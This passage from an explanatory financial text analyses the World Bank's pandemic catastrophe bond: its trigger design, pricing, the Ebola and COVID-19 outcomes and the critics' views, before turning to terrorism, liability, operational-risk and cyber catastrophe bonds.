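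Counts are more objective, but they are much less reliable than a seismograph reading because the WHO largely passes on what governments report. A government has a reason to find more cases if it expects a payout, and fewer if it fears travel bans. Madhav and colleagues recall that South Africa suffered for being the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19. The WHO was also not fully independent, since it supplied the data, attended the steering body and could receive part of the payout.

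Poor countries also miss many cases and deaths. The confirmation test needed laboratories, and Madhav and colleagues call it a cruel irony that the places with the fewest are often those that most need the money. The spread test had a similar weakness, because 20 people could die in a neighbouring country without 20 deaths entering its records. The Center for Global Development raises the possibility that this happened during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which never triggered the bond.

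Madhav and colleagues say a good trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. The pandemic bond did best on the last of these, since its prospectus set out the terms in 386 pages, but that length also shows that it was far from simple. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, the Zurich fund manager that also held Jamaica's bond, told Insurance Journal that investors were used to property claims and had never before studied how the WHO reports outbreaks. Some of them asked whether bodies carried across a border would count towards the 20 deaths. Complexity also harms trust when a contract doesn't pay, because the people waiting for the money may suspect that its drafters intended that result.

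### What the cover cost

Investors still wanted the bond. The Bank set out to sell at least $75 million of Class A and $25 million of Class B, and sold $225 million and $95 million. This demand also lowered the margins paid to investors. Artemis reported initial guidance of 7.25 to 8 percent for Class A and 12.25 to 13 percent for Class B, and the final margins were 6.9 and 11.5 percent.

The terms published by the World Bank (2017) give figures 0.4 points lower for both classes, 6.50 and 11.10 percentage points above LIBOR, which was then the standard interest rate for loans between banks. The Bank kept the investors' cash and has an AAA credit rating, so it most likely paid them 0.4 points less than LIBOR for the use of the money, plus the full premium of 6.9 and 11.5 percent for the pandemic risk. The higher figures are therefore the ones to compare with the expected loss.

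AIR, the only firm to model the risk, estimated the chance of a payout and the expected loss for each class. In the table, the swaps are assumed to cost the same as the bonds.

| | Class A | Class B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | $275 million | $150 million | $425 million |
| Chance of any payout in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% | |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% | 5.0% |
| Margin | 6.9% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
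| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Premium per year | $19.0 million | $17.3 million | $36.2 million |
| Modelled loss per year | $9.8 million | $11.6 million | $21.4 million |

Three years of cover at $36.2 million a year would cost $108.7 million. The World Bank later reported total premiums of $107.2 million, so the assumption about the swaps must be roughly right. Jonas gives a total of $115 million, including fees.

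The pandemic bond was not expensive by market standards. Jamaica's 2026 bond has a higher multiple, about 2.7. Multiples can mislead when expected losses differ this much, but the pandemic bond also paid investors less in percentage points above the expected loss, with 3.3 points on Class A and 3.8 on Class B, compared with 4.3 for Jamaica. The two deals are nine years apart, and prices move a good deal in that time. Still, Class B's 11.5 percent margin looks less extravagant given that the model implied a one-in-four chance of a payout over three years.

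AIR's estimate is uncertain because pandemics leave far fewer records than earthquakes do and their course depends on how people and governments behave. If the true expected loss was half of AIR's estimate, the multiples were 3.9 and 3.0. The premiums were a good bet on average only if the true expected loss was about 70 percent higher than the estimate.

The published numbers also reveal something about how likely the model made a severe coronavirus. Let c be the yearly chance that a coronavirus triggers Class A and f the chance that influenza does, both in percent, leaving aside the few years in which both might happen. If every influenza payout takes the whole class, then

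c + f = 4.92

0.1667c + f = 3.57

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.8333c = 1.35, so c is about 1.6 percent. If some influenza payouts take less than the whole class, c is smaller. Under the model, therefore, a coronavirus outbreak that caused more than 2,500 deaths and met all the other conditions would occur no more than about once in 60 years. COVID-19 arrived in the third year, but that alone does not discredit the model, since an event with a yearly chance of 1.6 percent has a chance of nearly 5 percent over three years.

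Specialist catastrophe bond funds bought 62 percent of the Class A bonds, but pension funds were the largest buyers of the riskier Class B, with 42 percent. Most of the money in both classes came from Europe. The bond was a doubtful way for these investors to diversify because, as Jonas pointed out in February 2020, a virus bad enough to wipe it out would probably hurt stock markets too. Multiples of 1.9 and 1.5 seem to offer little compensation for this danger.

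### Whether the Bank needed insurance

In February 2020 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote to a colleague that the pandemic bond was "like me insuring my toaster". He meant that the Bank had paid to protect itself against a loss it would hardly notice. The Center for Global Development likewise argued that because insurance buyers lose money on average, insurance makes sense only against losses that would be hard to bear, such as the loss of a house.

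For the Bank, $425 million was a small sum. In all but one of the previous nine years, its disbursements had changed by more than that from the year before. A credit rating agency had concluded that the Bank could double its borrowing without harming its rating. IDA alone was making $27 billion of new loans a year, according to Bloomberg Markets, and had ample liquid reserves. If the Bank had promised to pay the $425 million itself on the same terms, it would have saved the difference between the premium and the modelled loss, about $15 million a year.

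Kim argued that the PEF would make funding faster and more certain. Donors tend to give after a disaster is on the news, and he described a cycle of panic and neglect. The PEF would put the money in place beforehand, under rules that no steering body could change when it was needed. Countries could plan how to use a known sum, which would not shrink if donors had their own problems, as they probably would in a pandemic.

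This is a good argument for agreeing the money and the rules in advance, as the Center for Global Development accepts, but a weaker one for bringing in investors, because the Bank could have bound itself to the same rules and used its own funds. It might even have chosen better rules. An earlier trigger means more frequent payouts whoever provides the money, but investors also charge extra for uncertainty, which is greatest in the early weeks of an outbreak. A bank that bears the risk itself can accept a rough trigger, or let experts overrule it, without paying investors extra for the ambiguity.

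There are two replies on the Bank's behalf, and they carry some weight. A promise to oneself is easier to break than a contract with investors. In the middle of a crisis, a government or a rival department might have wanted the $425 million for something else, whereas nobody could divert the bondholders' principal to another cause before the trigger released it. (The Bank did hold the cash, but it owed it either to the PEF or to the investors.)

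The other reply is that donor governments paid much of the premium, although the Center for Global Development writes as if the Bank bore it. A legislature will more readily approve a fixed premium than an open-ended promise. If the Bank had advanced $196 million for a coronavirus and asked donors to repay it at $36 million a year, repayment would have taken more than five years, and the later instalments would have fallen due after the public had lost interest. The insurers and investors relieved the Bank of that political risk.

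Jonas's account of the premiums weakens this second reply. The launch announcement named Japan and Germany as the donors, but by her figures they contributed only $65 million of the $115 million in premiums, $50 million from Japan and $15 million from Germany. The other $50 million came from IDA, which already helped the same countries. With that $50 million, the Bank used money meant for the poorest countries to buy them a chance of more money later, and paid investors in rich countries a margin for providing it.

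She also thinks the Bank misjudged what had gone wrong in 2014. In her view, it had plenty of money then but lacked the staff to deliver it, and countries lacked health services that could use it. Clinics and laboratories would catch an outbreak while it was still only a few cases, and would produce the data whose absence made the insurance so hard to price. The PEF could not pay for any of them, and its premiums did not reward countries for building them, because any saving would have gone to the donors. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed the PEF and three other schemes for financing global health in *The devil’s in the detail*. They also count what else the money could have funded as a cost, and warn that proponents and closely associated organisations wrote most of the literature on such schemes.

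The Bank also hoped to start a market for pandemic bonds. The toaster comparison applies less well to that market's customers, who would have been governments and agencies with far smaller balance sheets, for whom $100 million in a bad year is a serious sum. The Center for Global Development agrees that pandemic bonds could one day suit them, once modellers understand the risk better. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re, one of the two reinsurers that helped design the bond, told Insurance Journal that his firm had always had more in mind than the PEF deal. On that view, the extra $15 million a year partly paid for a first set of models and contract terms that others could reuse. It would have been worth paying if other sponsors had followed, but the Bank itself did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

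## Two tests of the pandemic bond, Ebola from 2018 and COVID-19 in 2020

Two large outbreaks tested the pandemic bond during its three-year term. It paid nothing for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For COVID-19 it paid the maximum, but the last of the investors' money reached the PEF 136 days after the outbreak's official start. (The World Bank also began formal monitoring of a Lassa fever outbreak in Nigeria in 2018, which led to no payout.)

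### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Ebola broke out in the Congo twice in 2018. Health workers contained the first outbreak within months. The second began in the east that August and became the second largest Ebola epidemic on record.

Class B of the bond covered Ebola, and the death toll soon passed its thresholds for deaths. Artemis reported in December 2018 that enough people had died for a 30 percent payout, and in June 2019, with almost 1,400 dead, that a payout would now be 60 percent. Those shares of the $150 million in Class B bonds and swaps are $45 million and $90 million. When GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* appeared later in 2019, the Congo had recorded 3,243 cases and 2,169 deaths, but investors had still lost nothing.

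The Ebola outbreak did not meet the bond's condition on spread, which required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Ebola crossed into Uganda in June 2019, but only a few people died there, according to the Center for Global Development. The growth test may also have prevented a payout, since Artemis described it as still unmet that month.

GlobalCapital called the outcome a gross failure and argued that if any outbreak should have triggered the bond, it was this one. A defender could answer that the Bank had bought cover against diseases that spread across borders, and that this one hardly did. But an outbreak often stays in one country because somebody pays for vaccination, contact tracing and border checks. If that work keeps deaths across the border below 20, the country that needed the money gets none. Good disease control lowers the numbers that determined the pandemic bond's payout,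 whereas stronger buildings in Chile would not have lowered an earthquake's magnitude.

The PEF's cash window did pay. The World Bank reports that it provided $11.4 million for the first outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the second in 2019, or $61.4 million in all. The Congolese government asked for the money, the steering body approved it without needing a count of deaths in Uganda, and the PEF sent it directly to the WHO and UNICEF. Alliance magazine reports that the Bank released more than $410 million for Ebola in the Congo from sources other than the bond, so a $90 million payout would have added about a fifth.

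According to a fact sheet from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019), the cash window had held about $50 million, and the Ebola response had used all of it. When a new coronavirus appeared a few months later, the PEF apparently had little or no cash left for the early weeks, and the Bank's list of payments from the window includes only payments for Ebola.

### The COVID-19 timeline

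The table counts days from the official start of the outbreak, 31 December 2019.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Official start | 0 |
| 27 February 2020 | Iran reports 26 deaths, which satisfies the test on spread | 58 |
| 24 March | The 12-week wait is over | 84 |
| 9 April | AIR, the calculation agent, reports that the outbreak failed the growth test | 100 |
| 16 April | AIR reports that the outbreak has met every condition | 107 |
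| 24 April | The PEF receives $63.34 million from the swaps | 115 |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| 15 May | The PEF receives $132.51 million from the bonds | 136 |
| 30 September | The PEF has transferred all the money | 274 |

The dates the money arrived come from the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a page kept by the fund's trustee. Some accounts date AIR's second report to 17 April, the day it became public.

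The choice of official start date affected the timing. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* says that the process had taken 122 days by 9 April, which implies a start around 9 December, three weeks before the Bank's date. Counted from then, the 12 weeks would have ended around 2 March.

Investors expected the loss well before AIR confirmed it. In the last week of February, bids for Class B bonds averaged 45 to 55 cents on the dollar. By 2 March, Artemis had seen bids as low as 5 cents. These prices are rough because few dealers traded the bonds, but they suggest that investors had gone from seeing even odds of a loss to being nearly certain of one more than six weeks before the trigger.

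There was no such confidence about the date. Gulf Times reports that bondholders were divided in the week of AIR's first report. One asset manager's calculation indicated a loss, while another investor thought growth was still too low. Professionals with a large financial interest in the answer could not agree on what the formula would produce from published data.

### Where the time went

The first 58 of the 107 days before the trigger passed before enough people had died in a second country. The waiting period then added 26 days, from 27 February to 24 March, and the growth test added another 23. Seven of those 23 days were due to the failed first attempt. The other 16 were due to the two weeks of data that AIR needed for the second attempt and the three days before its report. Together, the waiting period and the growth test account for 49 days.

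After the trigger, the swaps took 8 days to pay and the bonds took 29, because bond payments had to wait for the monthly interest date. In *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, Artemis saw little reason to wait and expected the Bank to find a way to pay sooner, but the bond money arrived on the regular interest date, 15 May.

The last stage took the longest, with the final transfer to recipients coming 138 days after the PEF had received all the bond money investors owed. Much of the money may have moved early in that period, since the World Bank (2020) said on 27 April that payments could begin the following week, once governments had submitted their requests. A faster trigger would not have shortened this stage. The delay supports Olga Jonas's view that the Bank's difficulty in 2014 was delivering money rather than finding it.

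### How falling cases in China blocked the payout

China's cases and deaths were enough on their own to satisfy the tests on size. But the growth test pooled new cases from all the countries that borrow from the Bank, and new cases in China had been falling for weeks when AIR ran its first calculation. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* and GlobalCapital's *China’s Covid-19 clampdown scuppers pandemic bond payout* (2020) both explain that this decline outweighed the faster growth elsewhere.

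The 12-week test window made this worse because it moved forward only one week at a time. The rating agency DBRS Morningstar, quoted by Artemis, expected China's influence to fade only in late May, when the window would run from 24 February to 18 May. On the same pattern, the window for AIR's first report ran from 13 January to 6 April, and China's worst weeks fell in its first half.

In a simplified example of this effect, with invented numbers, an epidemic is dying down in one large country while combined new cases in all the smaller countries double every week.

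| New cases in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 900 | 800 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smaller countries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Total | 905 | 810 | 420 | 140 | 130 | 210 | 370 | 690 |

Suppose the test fits an exponential curve to the total over the latest six weeks and requires a growth rate above zero. In the smaller countries alone, the rate is 0.69 per week throughout, which is what doubling every week means. For the total, the results are:

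- weeks 1 to 6: −0.40, no payout
- weeks 2 to 7: −0.17, no payout
- weeks 3 to 8: +0.17, payout

In week 7 the smaller countries have 64 times as many new cases as in week 1, and the test still fails. It passes a week later, partly because the large country's second-worst week has dropped out of the window. AIR's actual calculation used a longer window and adjusted the data, but it had the same weakness.

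The actual test was met much earlier than DBRS Morningstar's remark about late May might suggest. Cases were rising quickly in Iran, Brazil, Turkey, Russia and Ecuador, all of which borrow from the World Bank, and by AIR's second report this growth presumably outweighed China's decline. Meenan warns against taking much comfort from the result, because the bond might easily not have paid if the WHO's reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

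The designers could have avoided the problem by applying the test only to the poorest countries. But early case numbers there were small and erratic, so a single laboratory clearing its backlog might have changed the result. Testing each country separately and requiring growth in several of them would have reduced that danger but added still more rules.

### The same outbreak with a simpler trigger

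If the contract had omitted the waiting period and the growth test but kept everything else, the outbreak would have met all the remaining conditions by about the end of February 2020. On 26 February, Artemis counted 2,715 deaths in China, more than the 2,500 that Class A required. The WHO had recorded over 80,000 laboratory-confirmed cases, so the outbreak almost certainly met the confirmation test. On 27 February, the Iranian government reported 26 deaths, though AIR would have had to wait for the WHO to publish that figure.

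The amount the bond would have paid at that point is less certain, because sources disagree about Class B. Class A would have released $45.8 million, its maximum for a coronavirus. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, more than 2,500 deaths released all of Class B, which would have made the total the same $195.84 million. But according to Artemis' *Coronavirus may trigger $196m World Bank cat bond & swap payout*, a full Class B payout also required more than eight countries besides China to have over 20 deaths each. In late February, only Iran had that many. If Class B's smaller payouts for a coronavirus were 30 or 60 percent, as for Ebola, the total would have been about $91 million or $136 million.

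The next table compares this version with two milder changes, on the assumption that AIR would have taken about three days to report, as it did in April.

| Trigger | Likely date of report | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 16 April | $195.84 million |
| Without the waiting period | Probably 16 April | $195.84 million |
| Without the growth test | About 27 March | $195.84 million |
| Without either | About 2 March | $195.84 million, or perhaps $91 million to $136 million |

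Removing the waiting period alone would probably have gained nothing, because an earlier growth calculation would have given more weight to China's decline and less to the new outbreaks elsewhere. AIR made no such calculation before 24 March. Removing the growth test alone would have brought the trigger forward by almost three weeks. This would not have reduced the payout, because 18 countries had passed 20 deaths by 23 March, and the bond money would have been paid a month earlier, on the April interest date instead of the May one.

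Removing both would have brought the payout forward by more than six weeks, though some of the money might not have been usable immediately, because a country could receive a grant only once it had reported a case. Of the poorest countries, 59 had done so by 31 March, but fewer had by late February. To send countries money before the disease reached them, the Bank would have had to change the spending rules as well as the trigger.

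None of these changes would have helped the Congo, where Ebola had lasted far longer than 12 weeks and failed the test on spread.

A looser trigger would also have cost more. At the ratio of premium to expected loss that investors accepted in 2017, each extra percentage point of expected loss on Class B would have added about $2.2 million a year to the premium. If dropping conditions had doubled the expected loss, Class B would have cost about $34.5 million a year instead of $17.3 million. Nobody has published an estimate from AIR's model of how much each condition saved, so it is hard to say whether seven weeks were worth the extra cost.

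### The critics

Critics had attacked the bond before COVID-19. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Jonas wrote in *Nature* that the Bank had made the bond attractive to investors by making a payout less likely. She considered it a good deal for investors but a bad one for global health. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* also cites her complaint that the triggers came very late.

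Her point about lateness is stronger than her point about investors. Investors will buy a bond that is likely to pay out if the coupon is high enough, so a low chance of payout mainly saves money for whoever pays the premium. Investors' interests did conflict with those of poor countries on coverage for the first weeks of an outbreak, when uncertainty makes it most expensive.

In *Pandemic emergency financing facility*, an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, Brim and Wenham (2019) applied the insurance criteria to past outbreaks, 60 of them according to the Bretton Woods Project. They found only two since 2006 that would have triggered a payout, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, and concluded that the criteria were too strict. Wenham suggested dropping the requirement for cross-border spread and covering more diseases, according to *World Bank pandemic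 financing scheme serves private sector interests over global health* (2019), a press release from their university, LSE.

Two payouts out of 60 outbreaks sounds damning, but it is close to what the Bank had bought. Class B covered both diseases, and AIR's model gave it a 9.44 percent chance of a payout each year. Over the 13 years from 2006 to 2018, that implies

13 × 0.0944 = 1.2 payouts

Brim and Wenham's count of two is a little higher, so it gives no reason to think that the model exaggerated the risk and led the Bank to overpay. It does show that the PEF's insurance was useless against most outbreaks, which is acceptable for cover against rare disasters if another fund pays for the common ones. The LSE press release notes that the WHO's contingency fund and the United Nations' central emergency fund had paid out regularly over the same years.

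Brim and Wenham also reported that the PEF had paid investors $114.5 million by mid-2019 and countries only $51.4 million. The first figure looks too high for two years, since the World Bank puts the premiums for the whole three-year term at $107.2 million. Brim and Wenham may have counted money that donors had committed but investors had not yet earned.

Their comparison also came before the COVID-19 payout, which exceeded the premiums by $88.6 million. Class B bondholders lost their entire $95 million after receiving about $31 million in premiums. Class A bondholders lost $37.5 million, the maximum loss for a coronavirus, but received about $46 million in premiums over the term, so they still came out ahead. One payout cannot show whether the price was fair, because the Bank would have paid the premiums and received nothing if the virus had appeared a year later.

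Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh considered even the maximum payout too expensive, too slow and too small. The criticism of its size is the hardest to answer. The $195.84 million was split among 64 countries, which received between $1 million and $15 million each, or $3.1 million on average. The Bank had announced a first package of up to $14 billion on 3 March, more than six weeks before the trigger, and later said it could provide up to $160 billion over 15 months. The PEF's money came as grants, unlike much of the Bank's, but amounted to only about a thousandth of that $160 billion.

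### The Bank's reply on timing

The World Bank responds to the charge of slowness by arguing that the payout came early for the countries it was meant to help. When the outbreak met the last condition, the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total. Artemis, which generally defended the deal, made the same argument. The designers had aimed to deliver money when these countries needed it, and the pandemic reached many of them later than China, Europe and the United States.

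This argument has some merit. If the bond had paid when Italy's hospitals were filling up, critics could not fairly have called it late for a country with ten cases. But the 0.62 percent is the figure for 31 March, the first day of the two-week period in which the growth test passed. AIR did not report until 16 April, and the first money reached the PEF on 24 April. By then the poorest countries had 35,195 reported cases, 7.6 times as many as on 31 March, according to the Bank's announcement of the grants. Their cases had doubled roughly every eight days, and seven weeks of growth at that rate would be about a 64-fold increase.

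When the bond money arrived in mid-May, the countries that could benefit had recorded more than 4,600 deaths, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. They had recorded about that many cases by the date in the Bank's reply.

A country's small share of reported cases is also weak evidence that its outbreak is small. Countries with few laboratories find few cases, and a country's share of the world total can fall while its own epidemic gets worse, if epidemics elsewhere grow faster. Meenan points out that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, already a sign of a serious crisis.

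Whether the payout was late depends mostly on its purpose. If the aim was to support poor countries between the first emergency response and the arrival of large-scale aid, a payout in late April was slow but defensible. But Insurance Journal noted in March 2020 that the Bank had described the bonds at their launch as a way to help stop a severe outbreak from becoming a pandemic. The WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, five weeks before the bonds were triggered. The contract's timetable was too slow to help prevent a pandemic when the virus spread so fast.

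The Center for Global Development notes that once a payout looks inevitable, the Bank can disburse the money in advance and reimburse itself later, and says that this happened with COVID-19. Advancing the money reduces the delay and is a sensible use of a strong balance sheet, but it also weakens the case for buying insurance, because it relies on the Bank having enough money of its own to pay first.

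### The end of the PEF

In October 2019, the Bank was preparing a second PEF, according to the LSE press release. It later abandoned its plans for another bond. The insurance expired on 15 July 2020 without renewal, and the PEF closed on 30 April 2021.

Lawrence Summers, who had compared the bond to insuring a toaster, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake", as Tacheva and colleagues report. He blamed governments that wanted an initiative to announce at the G7 and Bank officials who liked the sound of private sector involvement. Others thought the Bank had given up too soon. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* accepted that the deal had been flawed but called the format valuable. Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, likewise argued for improving on the experiment in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*. Meenan,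 who worked at the Centre, thought the designers had gone too far too quickly and should have started with a simple trigger and added to it. He also faulted the PEF for never making clear whether fast, cheap money for poor countries mattered more than creating a new market for investors. He noted that it could have achieved both aims and still overpaid for its insurance.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, relies on the kind of official judgement that the bond's designers had avoided. Under its rules, its board considers emergency grants mainly when the WHO declares an international health emergency (The Pandemic Fund, 2025). For COVID-19, that declaration came on 30 January 2020, four weeks before the deaths in Iran. For Ebola in the Congo, it came in July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak, but it did not require 20 deaths in Uganda. Even after a declaration,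 the board must examine each case and decide whether to release money, which is the discretion that Jim Yong Kim had wanted the insurance to remove.

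## Bonds on terrorism, liability and cyberattacks

Bonds on hurricanes, earthquakes and epidemics mostly cover events that nobody intends. Since 2003, sponsors have also used catastrophe bonds to cover terrorist attacks, industrial accidents, a bank's own mistakes and cyberattacks. Terrorists and hackers adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A flaw in widely used software can also cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

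### The 2006 World Cup

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the insurer AXA withdrew its cover against cancellation of the 2002 football World Cup. FIFA, the sport's governing body, found another insurer at a high price and looked for cheaper cover for the 2006 tournament. In autumn 2003 it sponsored Golden Goal Finance, a bond of about $260 million and the first to cover terrorism.

Investors in FIFA's World Cup bond would have lost 75 percent of their principal, or about $195 million, if the 2006 final had not produced an official result by 31 August 2007, according to Artemis' *Golden Goal Finance Ltd*. The bond did not cover cancellation because of a world war or a boycott. The final was scheduled for July 2006, so FIFA had more than a year to move or postpone it, and a single terrorist attack would probably not have triggered the bond.

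Anyone could easily check whether this trigger had been met, but its probability was much harder to estimate. *A Catastrophe Bond Niche* (Woo, 2004) explains how Woo's firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), used a logic tree, a method from safety studies of industrial plants. The modellers listed the factors that would decide the outcome, such as how attractive the tournament was as a target, what weapons the attackers had and how likely the intelligence services were to stop them. They then gave each factor several plausible values and calculated the risk for different combinations.

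Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance of a serious plot, a 10 percent chance that the plotters get past security, and a 25 percent chance that their attack prevents the final altogether. The risk is then

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

A more pessimistic expert who doubles all three numbers gets 0.4 percent, eight times as much. RMS's own estimates of the terrorism risk had a similar spread, from a best estimate of 0.05 percent to a highest estimate of 0.37 percent. Woo says that a factor of three is typical for natural hazards. The prospectus described the calculation in enough detail for investors to repeat it with their own numbers.

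Standard & Poor's declined to rate the bond, but Moody's gave it an investment-grade rating. Before the sale, nobody knew whether investors would demand 10 percentage points or more for such an ambiguous risk. They accepted 1.5 points above LIBOR, less than comparable natural hazard bonds paid. That was still four times RMS's highest estimate of the risk, which left plenty of room for error, but FIFA paid little because the risk was so small. Canadian Underwriter reports that the bond cost FIFA less than the cheapest insurance on offer. The tournament went ahead and investors made a profit.

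FIFA alone would have decided whether to cancel. It had little reason to cancel for the payout, since the bond protected about $260 million of sponsorship revenue that FIFA had already borrowed against. Woo contrasts this with the Pentagon's abandoned plan for a market in terrorism futures, where someone could have bet on an attack and then carried it out.

### Liability claims and a bank's mistakes

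The cost of an industrial accident can take years to settle, whereas it is clear within hours whether a football final has taken place. In July 2005, Oil Casualty Insurance, a Bermuda insurer, sponsored a $405 million bond called Avalon Re. The bond covered 90 percent of the insurer's liability losses above a three-year total of $300 million. It was sold in three classes of $135 million each, with Class C taking the first losses. Two independent firms modelled the risk, according to Canadian Underwriter (2005).

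The trouble began within months. In March 2006, the rating agency Fitch downgraded two of the classes after the insurer recorded a loss on an oil spill from a storage tank that Hurricane Katrina had damaged, as Insurance Journal reported. A much larger loss came from the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. Avalon Re should have matured in June 2008, but its maturity date moved back several times while the losses developed. In the end they came to $297 million for Buncefield and $17.1 million for a steam pipe explosion in New York, according to Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd*. The investors' share was

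90% × ($297 million + $17.1 million − $300 million) = $12.69 million

This was about 3 percent of the bond, and all of it fell on Class C. The final tally doesn't include the Katrina spill that had prompted the first downgrades. In 2009, before the outcome was known, Oil Casualty offered to buy back some of the Class B notes for at most 85 cents on the dollar, which was more than their market price at the time, according to Artemis' *Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. wants to buy back Avalon Re notes* (2009). The Class B notes lost nothing in the end, so anyone who accepted the offer gave up at least 15 percent of the notes' face value.

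In 2016, Credit Suisse bought protection against its own operational losses, such as those from staff fraud, accounting errors and IT failures. The insurer Zurich wrote the policy and passed most of the risk to a bond called Operational Re. Investors would lose principal if the bank's operational losses in one year exceeded 3.5 billion Swiss francs. Each event could count for at most 3 billion francs, so no single event could trigger the bond, according to Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd*.

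Using an internal model, the bank estimated the chance of a total loss at about 1 in 1,200. No year in its records from 2001 to 2014 would have cost investors anything. But those records could not confirm the model, because even a bond that paid out once in 50 years on average would have about a three in four chance of going 14 years without a payout.

Most of the specialist market stayed out of Credit Suisse's operational risk bond, and many managers of catastrophe bond funds thought the risk was hard or impossible to quantify, according to Artemis' *Operational Re, Credit Suisse’s op-risk cat bond, settles at CHF220m* (2016). Credit Suisse had hoped to sell CHF 630 million of notes but sold CHF 220 million. The notes paid coupons of 4.5 and 5.5 percent, between 20 and 40 times the expected losses of 0.15 to 0.2 percent.

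A bank might accept such a price because regulators set its minimum capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The deal reduced those assets by CHF 1.25 billion, according to Artemis' *Operational Re cat bond helps Credit Suisse RWA capital position*. If the bank had to hold an illustrative 10 percent, the deal freed CHF 125 million of capital. The coupons came to about CHF 11 million a year, or 9 percent of the freed capital, close to the return shareholders might have demanded for supplying it. Credit Suisse used the format again in 2018 and later sponsored a bond of about $461 million.

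### Terrorism in Britain

Pool Re, a reinsurer backed by the British government, covers damage to commercial property from terrorism. In February 2019 it sponsored a £75 million bond that covered part of its losses between £500 million and £700 million in a year, according to Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2019)*. The bond used an indemnity trigger and ran for three years.

Pool Re had handled only 16 terrorism claims in 25 years, totalling £635 million, which were too few to show how often losses in a single year would exceed £500 million. No outside firm modelled the bond, so investors relied on Pool Re's own model. Counter Terror Business' *Pool Re issues £75 million terrorism reinsurance bond* explains that Cranfield University had calibrated this model with computational fluid dynamics. Such simulations can trace a blast wave or a gas cloud through city streets, which helps estimate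 the damage from a given attack, but they cannot predict how often people will attempt one.

Investors nevertheless charged a fairly ordinary price. The coupon was 5.9 percentage points, about 2.2 times the expected loss of 2.71 percent. It exceeded the expected loss by 3.2 points, compared with at least 4.3 points for Operational Re, even though that bond was far less likely to pay out.

Moody's supplied an independent model for the third bond, in 2025, according to Pool Re (2025). This did not make the bond cheaper relative to its risk, since the multiple was 2.32, slightly higher than in 2019. In March 2026, Pool Re sold another £100 million at 5.5 points. The multiple returned to 2.18, according to the calculation in Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* (2026).

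The cover applies only if the British government certifies that an attack was terrorism. Unlike an earthquake, terrorism is defined partly by motive, which no instrument can measure, so the parties accepted an official judgement. The government has a financial interest in that judgement, because it lends to Pool Re if the reserves run out and so benefits when investors bear part of the loss.

### Cyber bonds that cover an insurer's losses

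The insurer Beazley sponsored what it called the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. If a single event during the bond's one-year term cost Beazley more than $300 million in claims under its cyber policies, investors would cover the excess, up to $45 million. The law firm Locke Lord (2023) notes that not all the terms are public because potential buyers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Beazley added two more tranches that year, and other insurers followed with larger deals.

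| Date | Sponsor and bond | Size | Term | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | Beazley, Cairney | $71.5 million | Up to one year | Indemnity |
| November 2023 | AXIS, Long Walk Re | $75 million | Two years | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Chubb, East Lane Re VII | $150 million | Two years | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $140 million | Two years | Indemnity |
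| December 2023 | Swiss Re, Matterhorn Re | $50 million | Two years | Industry loss |
| March 2024 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re | $13.75 million | One year | Parametric |
| May 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $160 million | Two and a half years | Indemnity |
| September 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $210 million | Three years | Indemnity |
| March 2025 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re | $20 million | One year | Parametric |
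| March 2026 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re | $35 million | One year | Parametric |

The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, puts the total for the bonds issued from late 2023 to September 2024 at around $800 million, a small sum in a market of more than $60 billion. Chubb's bond ran for two years. In December 2025 the same vehicle issued another $150 million, which suggests a renewal, though Artemis does not name the risk in its listing for that deal. The Artemis directory held 14 cyber bonds by March 2026, up from eight in March 2024.

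Most sponsors chose an indemnity trigger, so investors needed a scenario model to estimate how large the insurer's claims might be. Beazley's first bond used a model from CyberCube, a specialist firm, according to Artemis' *Beazley cyber cat bond (Cairney)*. Such models generally start with a hypothetical event, such as a flaw in a common operating system, then estimate which policyholders use that system and add up what the insurer would owe them. The least reliable estimate is usually the probability of the event, because no insurer has yet experienced an extreme one.

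### How Cumulus Re measures a cloud outage

Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, has Cumulus Re bonds that pay according to how long a cloud service is down, rather than according to claims. Many of the companies whose cyber risk it carries rent computing power from the same few cloud providers, so one long outage could lead many of them to file claims at once.

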